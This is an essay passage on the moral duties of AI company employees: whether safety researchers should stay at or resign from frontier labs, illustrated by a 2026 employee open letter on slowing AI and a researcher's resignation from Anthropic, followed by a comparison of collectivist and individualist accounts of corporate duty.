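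One reason for an employee to stay is that she can influence the firm's decisions. She sees test results that outsiders don't, knows whom to persuade and may be present when the firm decides. But this is a reason to stay only if people listen to her. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety research at OpenAI, wrote when he resigned that he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities, The American Bazaar reports. He now leads safety research at Anthropic, so someone who leaves a firm may be able to continue the work elsewhere.

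Influence can also fail because she never uses it. She may keep quiet about one release so that people will listen to her about a more important one, and then do the same next time. Meanwhile, her presence may reassure customers and regulators that careful people are in charge. She can guard against this by asking what her objections have changed in the past year and deciding in advance what would make her leave.

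Another reason to stay is that the firm would replace her, perhaps with someone less careful. This argument works only if she is hard to replace, so that her leaving would damage the firm's safety work. If the firm could easily hire someone just as good, her staying does little for the public, and the argument from influence fails as well. For a researcher who makes models more powerful, being hard to replace is instead a reason to leave, because her leaving would slow down the dangerous work.

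The argument that a researcher who quits will just be replaced is also weaker when a group quits. A firm can replace one researcher in a few months, but not fifty who leave together, and the people it tries to hire will want to know why they left. But if the most worried people keep resigning, those who remain will be the least worried. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* reports one such departure, days after Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4.6.

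A researcher who stays because someone worse would take her place reasons much as her firm does when it says it must build dangerous systems before less careful rivals do. If she doubts the firm's argument, she should be suspicious of her own. Hers may still be better, since testing a model usually creates less danger than building one.

She should probably stay as long as her work regularly changes dangerous decisions, and leave if it mainly makes those decisions look responsible. The duty to resign is weaker for someone who would lose a visa or couldn't support her family. Her duties don't end when she leaves. Collins thinks outsiders should also try to get companies to do what they ought, for example through how they vote and what they buy. A former researcher can do more than most outsiders, because she can tell a regulator what to look for.

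### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

Employees of several AI firms were among the 1,134 people who signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324 and listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a signatory.

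An open letter from frontier lab employees, reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to back international work on technology, rules and other ways to control how fast the automation of AI research advances. Mowshowitz notes that it asks for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

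Signing does more to meet someone's duty when they can do little else. A junior engineer can't negotiate an international agreement, so publicly asking for one may be about as much as she can do. Amodei can also change his company's release rules and offer terms to its rivals, so his signature does much less to meet his duty.

The companies' support made the letter easier to sign, which makes it weaker evidence that staff would oppose their employers. It was still useful, because a firm that would slow down if its rivals did should tell them so. Staff at different firms also need to know each other's positions. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a separate letter against some military uses of AI, after officials had allegedly tried to play the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's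 *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, six weeks after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" in a series of posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

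Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives a longer version of the posts in Turkish. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down and say "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to "call for different conditions". The quoted English is from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

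Coxon's complaint was about the race between Anthropic and its competitors, not a hidden breach of the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He also accepted that his leaving would not slow the race, so his decision fits Kutz's view that people can have reason not to take part in a wrong even if it will go ahead without them.

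He also seems to have wanted influence. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and probably had little say there, whereas his announcement had over 115 million views within about a day. The views don't show that any company changed what it did, but he could hardly have reached so many people from inside. Axios reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the danger.

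*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed. Both men may have chosen well, because someone who leads research on making AI systems safe has a stronger case for staying to influence the company than someone who helps to make them more powerful. But a senior person who thinks his company lacks a plan should also use his position to press the company not to build systems it doesn't know how to make safe.

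### If companies have no duties

Individualists hold that a company has no duties, so they can't derive its members' duties from it, but the members still have duties of their own. An engineer may not help to put strangers at unjustified risk, whoever employs her, just as she may not lend her car to a drunk friend. Founders and directors control the danger more directly, so they already owe as individuals most of what the company's duty would require of them.

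An individualist could add a duty to cooperate, under which each of Held's three pedestrians should have helped organise the rescue, and each of P&O's directors should have helped make sure someone was in charge of safety. Individualists can also use Atenasio's account of authorisation to hold a director answerable for what executives do on her behalf, without saying that the company did anything.

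The two views differ more over junior staff. For Collins, members have a duty simply because the company has one and they belong to it, even if they did not cause the problem, gain from it or have the power to solve it. An individualist has to base the duty on something about the employee herself, and for a payroll clerk there may be very little to base it on. The practical difference is small, however, because Collins asks little of people with so little power.

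The difference between Collins's view and the individualist's is larger for old wrongs. Suppose a new director joins a carmaker that cheated on emissions tests years ago and never compensated its victims. Collins can say that the company owes them compensation, so the director should vote to pay it. An individualist can say that the company still has the profits of the fraud, and that the director shouldn't help to keep them from the victims. But if the fraud lost money, there are no profits to hand over, and the director did nothing wrong. The individualist would then have to argue that she took on the company's debts by accepting the job, or else accept that the victims get only what the law gives them.
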